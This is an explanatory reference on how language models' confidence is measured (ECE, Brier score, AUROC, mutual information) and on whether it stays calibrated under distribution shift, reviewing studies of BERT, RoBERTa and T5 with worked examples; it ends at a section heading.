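# Whether language models' confidence stays reliable on unfamiliar text, and how the evidence compares with computer vision

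## How confidence is measured, and what shift can do to it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Its confidence is a number it can give with an answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Clinics that pass low-confidence readings to a doctor rely on this number, as do search tools that withhold answers below some confidence threshold.

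On text that resembles the training data, anyone with labelled examples can check a model's confidence and correct it if necessary. For other text, such as text from another decade, text in another dialect, or tweets instead of news, there are often no labels to check against, and this is where a warning would be most useful. Researchers call this difference between training data and later data a distribution shift, and they disagree about how it affects confidence. Some hold that training on huge amounts of varied text keeps confidence reliable even on unfamiliar material. Others hold that confidence stops being reliable at about the point where the text becomes unfamiliar. Still others attribute unreliable confidence to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The dispute is partly about facts and partly due to the word "reliable", which covers several properties,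 and a model can have some of them without the others.

### Classifiers and generators

Language models usually learn in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts pieces of text from the text around them, so the text itself supplies the answers and nobody has to label it. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on labelled examples of one task, such as a few thousand film reviews marked positive or negative. The main reason for the two stages is that a pretrained network needs fewer labelled examples to learn a task. In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) used Danish, English and Finnish training sets of at most 15,000 sequences. These were too small to train a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) from scratch, so they fine-tuned pretrained ones.

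The English model they used was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, which means it reads a whole passage at once and turns it into lists of numbers that represent the content. During pretraining, it learns to fill in words that have been hidden from it. To turn it into a classifier, a researcher adds a final layer with one output per label and fine-tunes the whole network. The classifier gives every label a score for each input and can only choose among those labels.

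A generative model, such as those in the GPT series, reads from left to right, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), appends a token, and repeats. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) treats this as classification too, with the preceding tokens as the input and the entire vocabulary as the possible classes. The analogy is exact for a single token, but an answer is a string of tokens, and many strings mean the same thing. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" without any doubt about the city. The probability of a string therefore mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out. It also shrinks as the string gets longer.

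Researchers measure a language model's confidence in several ways. They can set multiple-choice questions and read the probability the model gives to a single letter, or sample many answers and count how often they agree. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or train a probe, a small second model that uses the first model's internal states to predict whether its answer is right. With any of these methods, most of the measures below require someone to mark each free-text answer as right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this loses information about answers that are partly right.

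### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's raw outputs, its logits, are numbers of any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If label $k$ has the score $z_k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the film-review classifier gives "positive" a score of 2.2 and "negative" a score of 0. Then $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and $e^0$ is 1, so the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Scores of 0.4 and 0 would give 60% and 40%. A classifier's "confidence" usually means the larger of the two, the maximum probability. The formula doesn't guarantee that this number matches how often the classifier is right. The probabilities add up to one for any input, even one that isn't a film review, such as a soup recipe.

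Predictive entropy uses the whole set of probabilities and not just the top one:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one label and greatest when the labels share it equally. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, a 60/40 split has 0.97, and a 50/50 split has 1, the maximum for two labels. With two labels, entropy and maximum probability always rank inputs by confidence in the same order, but with three the rankings can differ. For example, 60/40/0 and 60/20/20 have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

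High entropy can have two causes. One is ambiguity in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) gives the example "I saw her duck", which has two correct readings. More training data would not settle which one the speaker meant. The other cause is ignorance in the model, called epistemic uncertainty. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli described *canali* on Mars, and translators wrote "canals", although the Italian word can also mean "channels". Without context the word is ambiguous to anyone, but a translation system that has only seen it mean "canals" also doesn't know the second meaning, and could learn it from examples of that meaning. In theory, ignorance rather than ambiguity should rise on unfamiliar text, which is why people want to measure the two separately.

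The standard tool for that is mutual information, and it takes more than one prediction per input. These may come from an ensemble, several separately trained models, or from a single model run repeatedly with random parts of it switched off (the trick goes by the name of Monte Carlo dropout). With $M$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average $\bar p$,

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

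The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the part attributed to ambiguity. If two models both give "positive" and "negative" a 50% probability each, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero, and all the uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity. If one model instead gives 100% to "positive" and the other gives 100% to "negative", the average is still 50/50, but each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

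Researchers dispute how well mutual information captures ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) objected in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a measure of ignorance should peak when the learner knows nothing. The usual way to represent knowing nothing is a belief spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, but the mutual information for that belief is only about 0.28 bits, far below that of the two flatly contradictory models. It seems safest to read mutual information as a measure of disagreement, which often accompanies ignorance. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between ambiguity and ignorance is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the kind of model and the features it uses.

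### Matching, ranking, detecting

"Reliable confidence" can refer to three properties. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Error ranking is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. Shift detection is whether confidence drops on inputs from an unfamiliar source.

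The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that made the measure common in deep learning, compute it by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and comparing each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

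Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, so fuller bins weigh more.

If a classifier labels ten film reviews, its predictions can be grouped into bins by confidence. In the first bin, its confidence is 90% on five reviews and it gets four right, so its accuracy is 80% and the gap is 10 percentage points. In the second, its confidence is 60% on the other five and it gets three right, so there is no gap. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0, or 5 percentage points.

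The Brier score skips the bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, the squared error at 90% confidence is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the ten answers is 0.205, and lower is better. Some papers, including *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), instead average the squared error over every possible label. This gives the same result with two labels but a much smaller one with a thousand, so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

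For error ranking the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph that nobody needs in order to understand the number. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; in the words of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), AUROC is "simply how often you would win that bet". A tie counts as half a win. With $R$ for the set of right answers and $W$ for the wrong ones,

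$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac12\,\#\{c_i = c_j\}}{|R|\,|W|}, \qquad i \in R,\; j \in W$$

The ten reviews contain seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3, and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

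Right and wrong are crude categories, and some studies rank by loss instead, meaning the penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Ulmer and colleagues compared uncertainty with loss by means of Kendall's tau. This takes every pair among $n$ items and counts whether two rankings put the pair in the same order (concordant) or in opposite orders (discordant):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

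Kendall's tau compares how sentences rank by uncertainty with how they rank by loss. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For example, if three sentences have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and losses of 0.2, 1.1 and 0.7, they make three pairs. In two pairs the more uncertain sentence has the higher loss, and in the other it has the lower loss, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

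Shift detection uses the same AUROC formula, but to compare unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones instead of wrong answers with right ones. The expectation is that the unfamiliar input in each pair will have the higher uncertainty. Two papers can therefore both report "AUROC of confidence" but measure different things.

### How the measures come apart

If the film-review classifier instead gave all ten answers 70% confidence and got seven right, its single bin would have a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70%, so its ECE would be zero. But all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer would be ties, so its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would not help anyone decide which three answers to double-check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of case to argue for reporting both ECE and AUROC.

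A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, ranking its right answers above its wrong ones perfectly while being badly overconfident. Suppose a third classifier gives 99% confidence to its seven right answers and 95% to its three wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a cut-off at 97% would catch every mistake. But its average confidence is 97.8%, while its accuracy is 70%. With bins ten points wide, all ten answers fall into the top bin, so the ECE is the gap between those two figures, 27.8 points.

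The Brier score reflects both faults because it combines three parts: the inherent uncertainty of the outcomes, minus resolution (how far the accuracy of different confidence groups spreads around the average), plus a penalty for miscalibration. The constant model scores 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.210. The original model scores 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205, which is slightly better because its resolution outweighs its overconfidence. A similar pattern appears in real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated in words with confidence taken from the consensus among a model's answers. The ECEs were 3.6 and 4.3 points, a difference within the noise, but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution. Judged by ECE alone, the two signals would have looked equally good, although the ECEs came from partly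 different questions, which weakens the comparison.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Splitting the third classifier's top bin in two raises its ECE from 27.8 to 29.2 points, with no change in the model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers, found that the number of bins could determine whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. Small samples also inflate the estimate. If each of ten answers has a 70% chance of being right, exactly seven will be right only about 27% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a positive ECE in nearly three out of four trials. Differences of a point or two between papers that use different bins and test set sizes therefore deserve little weight.

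### What changes when the inputs change

Now give the original classifier ten restaurant reviews. Suppose the vocabulary of praise is close enough to that of film reviews that the scores come out as before, five answers at 90% and five at 60%, but only four of the ten are right. If two of those are in each group, the gaps are 50 and 20 points, and

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac12 \times 50 + \tfrac12 \times 20 = 35 \text{ points}$$

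It was 5 before. The model's confidence has not moved at all, and the whole increase comes from the fall in accuracy.

If three of the four right answers had instead been in the 90% group and one in the 60% group, the gaps would be 30 and 40 points, and ECE would again be 35. But error ranking would be better than it was on film reviews.

| Case | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC, right against wrong |
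|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original classifier | 70% | 75% | 5 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 70% for every answer | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Film reviews, 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 70% | 98% | 28 | 0.271 | 1.00 |
| Restaurant reviews, ranking lost | 40% | 75% | 35 | 0.385 | 0.50 |
| Restaurant reviews, ranking kept | 40% | 75% | 35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |

Shift detection fails in both restaurant cases because the confidences are the same as on the film reviews, so the AUROC for telling the two sources apart is 0.5. A study that reported only ECE would find much worse calibration in these cases, while one that reported only error ranking might find an improvement.

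Ovadia and colleagues wanted confidence to fall in step with accuracy under shift, so that calibration would hold steady. This goal conflicts with shift detection in one important case, when the shift leaves accuracy unchanged. Had the classifier been as accurate on restaurant reviews as on film reviews, well-calibrated confidence would have stayed the same, and a test of shift detection would have counted that as a failure. Ulmer and colleagues, who use such a test, state that they do not recommend confidence as a detector of unfamiliar text. They use detection to check whether uncertainty rises when the model is given text it cannot handle well.

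Ovadia and colleagues distinguish altered inputs that still have a correct label among the classifier's options from inputs that have none. A sentiment classifier can label a restaurant review positive or negative, but neither label fits a soup recipe. There is then no accuracy for confidence to match, so the classifier can only signal that the input is unfamiliar, at best by spreading its probability evenly across the labels. Text can also shift in topic, dialect, period or genre, and these shifts are harder to tell apart than a blurred photograph is from a sharp one.

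### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair for miscalibration is also about the simplest. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, and one below 1 does the reverse. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. With two labels, the ranking of inputs by confidence doesn't change either, so the AUROC for detecting errors stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore does little for a model whose confidence ranks its answers poorly. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports this pattern in a language model, whose ECE was competitive after scaling but whose AUROC was unsatisfactory.

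Researchers choose $T$ by minimising the average loss, $-\log p$ of the correct label, on labelled examples that were not used in training. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the average loss expected under the model's own probabilities equals the actual average loss on those examples. They also show that the search has a single solution as long as the model gets at least one example wrong. If it gets them all right, as can happen with a very small set, the best temperature shrinks towards zero, which makes the model even more confident.

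On the ten film reviews, the best temperature is about 1.54. It lowers confidence from 90% to 81% on some answers and from 60% to 56% on the others, and ECE falls from 5 points to about 2. Real gains can be much larger. Guo and colleagues cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3 by fitting a single number.

They also state that this requires the examples used for fitting and the later data to come from the same distribution. With $T$ still at 1.54, confidence on the restaurant reviews now averages 69% and accuracy is still 40%, so ECE is 29 points, which is lower than 35 but far above 2. The fitted temperature corrected for the model's overconfidence on film reviews, but the model is far more overconfident on restaurant reviews. Ovadia and colleagues observed the same pattern on real data, mostly images. Temperature-scaled models had low ECE when the shift was slight, and ECE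 rose as the shift grew.

A new temperature fitted to restaurant reviews would do better, but raising $T$ can only lower a two-label confidence towards 50%, never below it. With an accuracy of 40%, confidence would still be at least 10 points too high. Fitting the temperature also requires labelled restaurant reviews, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

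## The case that pretraining keeps confidence reliable

The main argument for pretraining is that text can be new to the fine-tuning data but still resemble text the network was pretrained on. A film-review classifier that starts from random weights learns only from film reviews, while a pretrained one has also learned from a great deal of other text, very likely including restaurant reviews. Training on praise and complaint in many kinds of writing should help the network lose less accuracy when the subject changes. It also gives the network some basis for assigning lower confidence when the text is hard.

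A second reason is that the training objective rewards accurate confidence. During pretraining, the loss on each word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that was actually there. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "good" 70% of the time and "bad" 30% of the time. A model that gives "good" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), while one that gives it 90% has an average loss of 0.76. The average loss is lowest at exactly 70%, so the objective favours a model whose probabilities match how often each word occurs. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites it as the reason BERT-family models are "moderately well-calibrated out of the box". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument from single tokens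 to the meaning of whole answers, for models trained with this loss.

Both arguments have gaps. The loss rewards a match only with the text the network trained on, so reliability on other text has to come from the breadth of pretraining. Fine-tuning after pretraining can also undo some of the benefit. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) further fine-tuned a public emotion classifier on one dataset and tested it on others. Its average score on those other datasets was two points lower than before the extra training. Only experiments can show how much of pretraining's benefit remains after fine-tuning.

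Most of those experiments date from 2020 to 2022. They mainly cover BERT and its successors, which were the field's standard tools at the time. These encoders had up to 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were fine-tuned on English text to choose among a handful of labels. The experiments did not cover the much larger generative models behind today's assistants.

### Accuracy and the detection of foreign text

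In the restaurant example, ECE rose only because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. A model that loses less accuracy under shift should therefore stay better calibrated, even if its confidence doesn't change either. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy thirteen models lost under shift. They used seven datasets, split or paired so that the test text differed from the training text in style, topic or vocabulary.

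The older models in the comparison either counted words or used word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent single words. Some of them passed the vectors to an LSTM, an earlier network design that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM trained on long amateur film reviews got 90% right on reviews of that kind and 64% on short ones by professional critics. BERT's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Another test measured how well a model's similarity scores for pairs of captions correlate with people's scores. When the captions came from videos instead of photographs, an LSTM's result fell from 76 to 38, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained on about ten times as much text, stayed at 94. RoBERTa still dropped from 91 to 76 on the same measure between two kinds of news text.

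Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether classifiers' confidence could be used to detect unfamiliar text. They trained the classifiers on film-review sentences, then gave them text with no sentiment to classify, such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. Using confidence alone, BERT and RoBERTa distinguished the unrelated text from the film reviews with an average AUROC of 88 to 89, where 50 is chance. The seven older models averaged between 49 and 73. The word-counting model scored 17 on the newsgroup posts, meaning it was usually more confident on those posts than on film reviews.

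An AUROC of 88 still leaves many errors. A threshold set to catch 95% of the foreign text would also have flagged a third of the genuine film reviews with the base version of BERT, and 43% with RoBERTa. Hendrycks and colleagues called detection by pretrained models "still far from perfect".

They could only partly explain the advantage. The amount of text can't be the whole reason, because one set of word vectors was trained on 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. They suggested that the variety of the text and the pretraining task might both contribute. But Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on noisy data and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than the traditional ones.

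### Calibration on shifted data

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured calibration, which none of the work above does. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, which have 110 million parameters each, with two networks that had no pretraining. Decomposable Attention (DA), the simpler of the two, has 382,000 parameters, and ESIM has 4 million. They trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and on a related dataset with a different distribution of text. They averaged the results over five runs with different random starts.

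They chose three tasks on which they expected accuracy to drop sharply:

- Inference: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models trained on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and moved to MNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing.
- Paraphrase: decide whether two sentences mean the same. The models trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP) and moved to pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
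- Commonsense: pick the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The models trained on SWAG and moved to HellaSWAG, whose makers designed the wrong answers to fool pretrained models.

Each cell in the table gives the figure on the familiar dataset and then the figure on the shifted one.

| Model | Inference: accuracy (%) | Inference: ECE | Paraphrase: accuracy (%) | Paraphrase: ECE | Commonsense: accuracy (%) | Commonsense: ECE |
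|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.6 → 57.1 | 1.02 → 8.79 | 85.9 → 83.4 | 3.37 → 9.79 | 46.8 → 32.5 | 5.98 → 40.37 |
| ESIM | 88.3 → 60.9 | 1.33 → 12.78 | 87.8 → 84.0 | 3.65 → 8.38 | 52.1 → 32.1 | 7.01 → 19.57 |
| BERT | 90.0 → 73.5 | 2.54 → 7.03 | 90.3 → 87.6 | 2.71 → 8.51 | 79.4 → 34.5 | 2.49 → 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2 → 78.8 | 1.93 → 3.62 | 91.1 → 86.7 | 2.33 → 9.55 | 82.5 → 41.7 | 1.76 → 11.93 |

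The paper is best known for its comparisons on shifted data for inference and commonsense. On MNLI, RoBERTa's ECE is 3.62 points and ESIM's is 12.78. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's is 11.93 and DA's is 40.37. But both comparisons use the worse of the two untreated baselines. Against the better one, RoBERTa's ECE is lower by a factor of 2.4 on MNLI and 1.6 on HellaSWAG.

The HellaSWAG result is the best evidence in the table that a pretrained model's confidence falls when a task is harder. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's was at least 80% on SWAG and at most 54% on HellaSWAG. It fell by at least 27 points, about two thirds of the 41-point fall in accuracy. DA's average confidence was at most 53% on SWAG. On HellaSWAG, its accuracy was 32% and its ECE was 40 points, so its average confidence almost certainly rose, to somewhere near 73%.

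On MNLI, much of RoBERTa's advantage comes from accuracy. Dividing each model's ECE on MNLI by the accuracy it lost between SNLI and MNLI gives 0.29 for RoBERTa, 0.32 for DA, 0.43 for BERT and 0.47 for ESIM. That order has little to do with pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa had smaller calibration errors in large part because they lost less accuracy. This helps users, but it is a different benefit from having confidence scores that indicate when a model is likely to be wrong.

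On tweets, however, RoBERTa's ECE (9.55) is higher than ESIM's (8.38). All four models have an ECE between 8 and 10 points there, although none loses as much as 5 points of accuracy. One possible reason is that the labels changed along with the text. TwitterPPDB counts two tweets as paraphrases if they link to the same web page, which is a looser definition than the one used for the Quora labels. Pretraining on varied text may prepare a model for the language of tweets, but it can't prepare it for a different definition of a paraphrase.

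The HellaSWAG figures look less solid because BERT's calibration was good on one half of the data and bad on the other. Desai and Durrett split the public questions into two halves of about 5,000 each, one for development and one for testing, and the table above gives the test results. Their appendix reports that BERT's ECE was only 2.24 on the development half, compared with about 13 on the test half. RoBERTa's ECE on the development half was 5.71, and its accuracy was 59% there, compared with 42% on the test half. Chance can't explain such a large accuracy gap with so many questions, so the halves probably held different material.

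### Ten pretrained models compared

Two models gave only limited evidence about pretraining in general. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) tested five families: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA. Each family had a base size of 109 to 140 million parameters and a large size of 335 to 350 million, and each result came from six runs. The study used three pairs of datasets, with the first in each pair for training and the second as unfamiliar text. One pair went from IMDb film reviews to Yelp restaurant reviews, a real version of this reference's running example. Another went from SWAG to HellaSWAG. The third went from the many genres of MNLI to the captions of SNLI, the reverse of Desai and Durrett's direction.

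Calibration got worse under shift in every family. It got worse even in the reversed pair, where models trained on varied text were tested on a narrow kind, which might have seemed easier.

The families ranked in roughly the same order across tasks and on both familiar and shifted data. ELECTRA had the lowest ECE or close to it throughout, the lowest error rate, and the best error ranking. In pretraining, ELECTRA learns to spot words that another model has swapped in, and it learns from every word in the passage, whereas BERT learns only from the hidden ones. BERT, with by far the smallest pretraining collection (16 gigabytes, against 85 to 161 for the others), had the highest ECE on familiar data. XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled order, degraded most under shift. The comparison can't establish what caused these differences, because the families differ in text, task and design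 at once, and Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain new networks that would separate these factors.

#### Size

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. Xiao and colleagues found that the large version of a pretrained encoder was usually slightly worse calibrated than the base version on familiar data, but better calibrated on shifted data. The exception was commonsense reasoning, where the large versions were clearly better calibrated on familiar data too.

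Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, had already found the main pattern in smaller models. They tested five BERT models, ranging from 4 million to 110 million parameters, and the compact ALBERT. On six familiar datasets, the small models were about as well calibrated as the base version of BERT, and sometimes better. The differences became large when models trained on SNLI were tested on MNLI. ECE was 19.6 points for the smallest model, about 15 for the three middle ones, and 7.3 for the base version of BERT. When models trained on Quora were tested on tweets, ECE ranged only from 7.6 to 10.0, so size made little difference there, just as pretraining had made little difference in Desai and Durrett's results.

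Reliable confidence doesn't seem to depend on the number of parameters. ALBERT has as many layers as BERT, and they are just as wide, but they all share one set of parameters, so the model has only 12 million. Its ECE on MNLI was 8.4, close to BERT's. Accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 48% for the smallest model to 67% for ALBERT and 70% for BERT. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that on shifted data, models with lower error rates tended to have lower ECE.

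Hendrycks and colleagues reported that larger models were not more robust, but they measured robustness as the gap between accuracy on familiar and on shifted text. A larger model can be more accurate on both without narrowing that gap. The large version of BERT lost 5.3 points of accuracy going from short to long film reviews, and the base version lost 4.4. The large version was still slightly more accurate on the long reviews.

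Later results make the benefit of size look less dependable. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a Google study of text and image models, fine-tuned three sizes of T5, a pretrained network that reads with an encoder and writes its answer as text. Size had no consistent effect on calibration on subsets of the data where superficial cues mislead a model. Small models can also be less well calibrated than larger ones even before any deliberate shift. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) reports an ECE of about 3 points for BERT models with six or more layers, and 16.5 for one with four.

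#### Repairs

Xiao and colleagues tried four ways of improving the confidence of a fine-tuned model. Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on familiar data, worked best and needed the least compute. Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes came second, and an ensemble of five models came third. The last method treated the final layer's weights as random and averaged fifty sampled predictions, which made ECE worse.

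The improvements were larger on shifted data than on familiar data. We would expect this if the models were overconfident on both, but more so on shifted data, as the classifier in the worked example was.

The ensembles did worse than expected, since Ovadia and colleagues had found them the strongest method under shift in their own comparison. Xiao and colleagues suggested an explanation specific to pretraining. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Five fine-tuned copies of BERT all start from the same pretrained checkpoint, so their errors probably stay closely related, whereas five networks that start from different random weights can end up very different from one another. The ensembles did lower the error rate.

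Some methods that use averaging can still improve calibration. Tran and colleagues combined an efficient ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, with a final layer designed to lower confidence on inputs far from the training data. For T5, this cut ECE by roughly 3 points on both familiar and shifted text. The middle-sized model with these additions was better calibrated on average than the largest model without them, so the additions helped more than the extra size did.

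#### Training losses

Xiao and colleagues also compared five losses for fine-tuning, using only the base version of BERT. The standard one is cross-entropy, the same $-\log p$ used in pretraining. Three others gave better calibration. Label smoothing trains the model towards targets that leave some probability on the wrong labels, focal loss gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, and the third adds a penalty for miscalibration to cross-entropy. The fifth loss, the Brier score itself, did not beat these three.

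Unusually, label smoothing and the Brier score gave lower ECE on the shifted data than on the familiar data. Label smoothing lowers a model's confidence in all its predictions, which can leave it underconfident on familiar data but about right on shifted data. Dan and Roth found label smoothing most useful for small models. It reduced the smallest model's ECE on MNLI from 19.6 to 3.7, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 18.3.

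Xiao and colleagues recommended focal loss because it combined a low ECE with the best shift detection. False alarms were still common on the film and inference tasks. The researchers thought this was probably because the models remained accurate on the shifted text, in which case a high false alarm rate is not a flaw.

### Better calibrated and well calibrated

This literature conflates two claims, that pretrained models are better calibrated under shift than the alternatives and that they are well calibrated. The evidence for the first is fairly good. BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated than both older models on two of Desai and Durrett's three shifts, and their confidence was by far the best at identifying foreign text. Similarly, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained models were substantially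 better calibrated under shift than ones trained from scratch.

It is less clear that pretraining is the cause. Desai and Durrett's comparison changes the network's design, size and pretraining together, and even their older models were partly pretrained, since they used word vectors learned from a large collection of text. Their results can be compared with Dan and Roth's, because both teams took models from SNLI to MNLI, used ten bins, and got nearly the same ECE for BERT (7.0 and 7.3). Dan and Roth's smallest pretrained model has about as many parameters as Desai and Durrett's ESIM, but it was less accurate and its ECE was higher (19.6 against 12.8). Pretraining evidently did not keep confidence reliable without a network large enough to make use of it.

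*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) ran a cleaner test on familiar data, comparing a pretrained T5 with the same network trained from a random start and with three simpler models. Pretraining raised both accuracy and confidence. Whether ECE rose or fell depended on which of the two rose faster, which in turn depended on whether the dataset left room for accuracy to improve. Pretraining also consistently raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues concluded that such models mostly don't give low confidence to the answers they get wrong.

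That conclusion is stronger than this measure can support. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet it is 90% confident in its wrong answers. For the same reason, more accurate models will tend to look bad on this measure. The finding about ECE is harder to dismiss, because it means that whether pretraining appears to help can depend on which datasets a study uses. Chen and colleagues found that calibration, which usually gets worse under shift, can be better on the unfamiliar data when the familiar data are harder.

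In Desai and Durrett's 2020 results, BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated on familiar datasets, with ECEs of 1.8 to 2.7 points. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still summarises the finding as pretrained encoders being "well-calibrated under finetuning". But on the shifted datasets, five of their six ECEs were between 7 and 13 points. RoBERTa's error of 12 points on HellaSWAG is a great improvement on 40, but the model was right only 42% of the time with a stated confidence of about 54%.

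Confidence is less reliable under harder shifts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words whether or not one follows from the other. T5's average confidence was 92%, but it got only 55% right, when guessing would get about 50%.

ECE is not always low on familiar data, either. When Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to recognise four emotions in social-media posts, ECE was about 13 points on the dataset each was trained on. It was 20 to 23 points on other datasets, and a temperature fitted on the familiar data reduced that only to between 10 and 12. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference from Desai and Durrett's 2020 results, since they fine-tuned on 74,000 to 549,000 examples per task, while all ten emotion datasets together hold about 67,000 texts. Different annotators also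 labelled the emotion datasets under different guidelines, so here too the labels shifted along with the text.

In 2020 the alternative to a fine-tuned encoder was an LSTM. Piccolo and colleagues instead compared their fine-tuned encoders with language models that had no training on any of the ten datasets and gave a probability to each of the four emotions. These models had ECEs of 7 to 10 points, lower than the encoders' ECEs on familiar data and much lower than those on unfamiliar data. The result suggests that fine-tuning on one narrow dataset can remove some of the reliability that pretraining provides. It isn't evidence against pretraining, because the language models are pretrained too.

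## The case that reliability ends with familiar text

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps identify its mistakes. In 2022, Ulmer and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing pretrained models with LSTMs trained only on the task's training set, and checking how well each model's uncertainty tracked its loss. They concluded that pretrained models do best on familiar text, but that on shifted text their uncertainty tracks their errors less well than an LSTM's does. More training data could make this worse.

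If that holds generally, pretraining makes a model's confidence more reliable on text where users can already check it and less reliable where they can't. But the evidence is limited, since most of it comes from 109 Danish sentences and several figures in the paper's main table are hard to reconcile with one another.

### Confidence far from the training data

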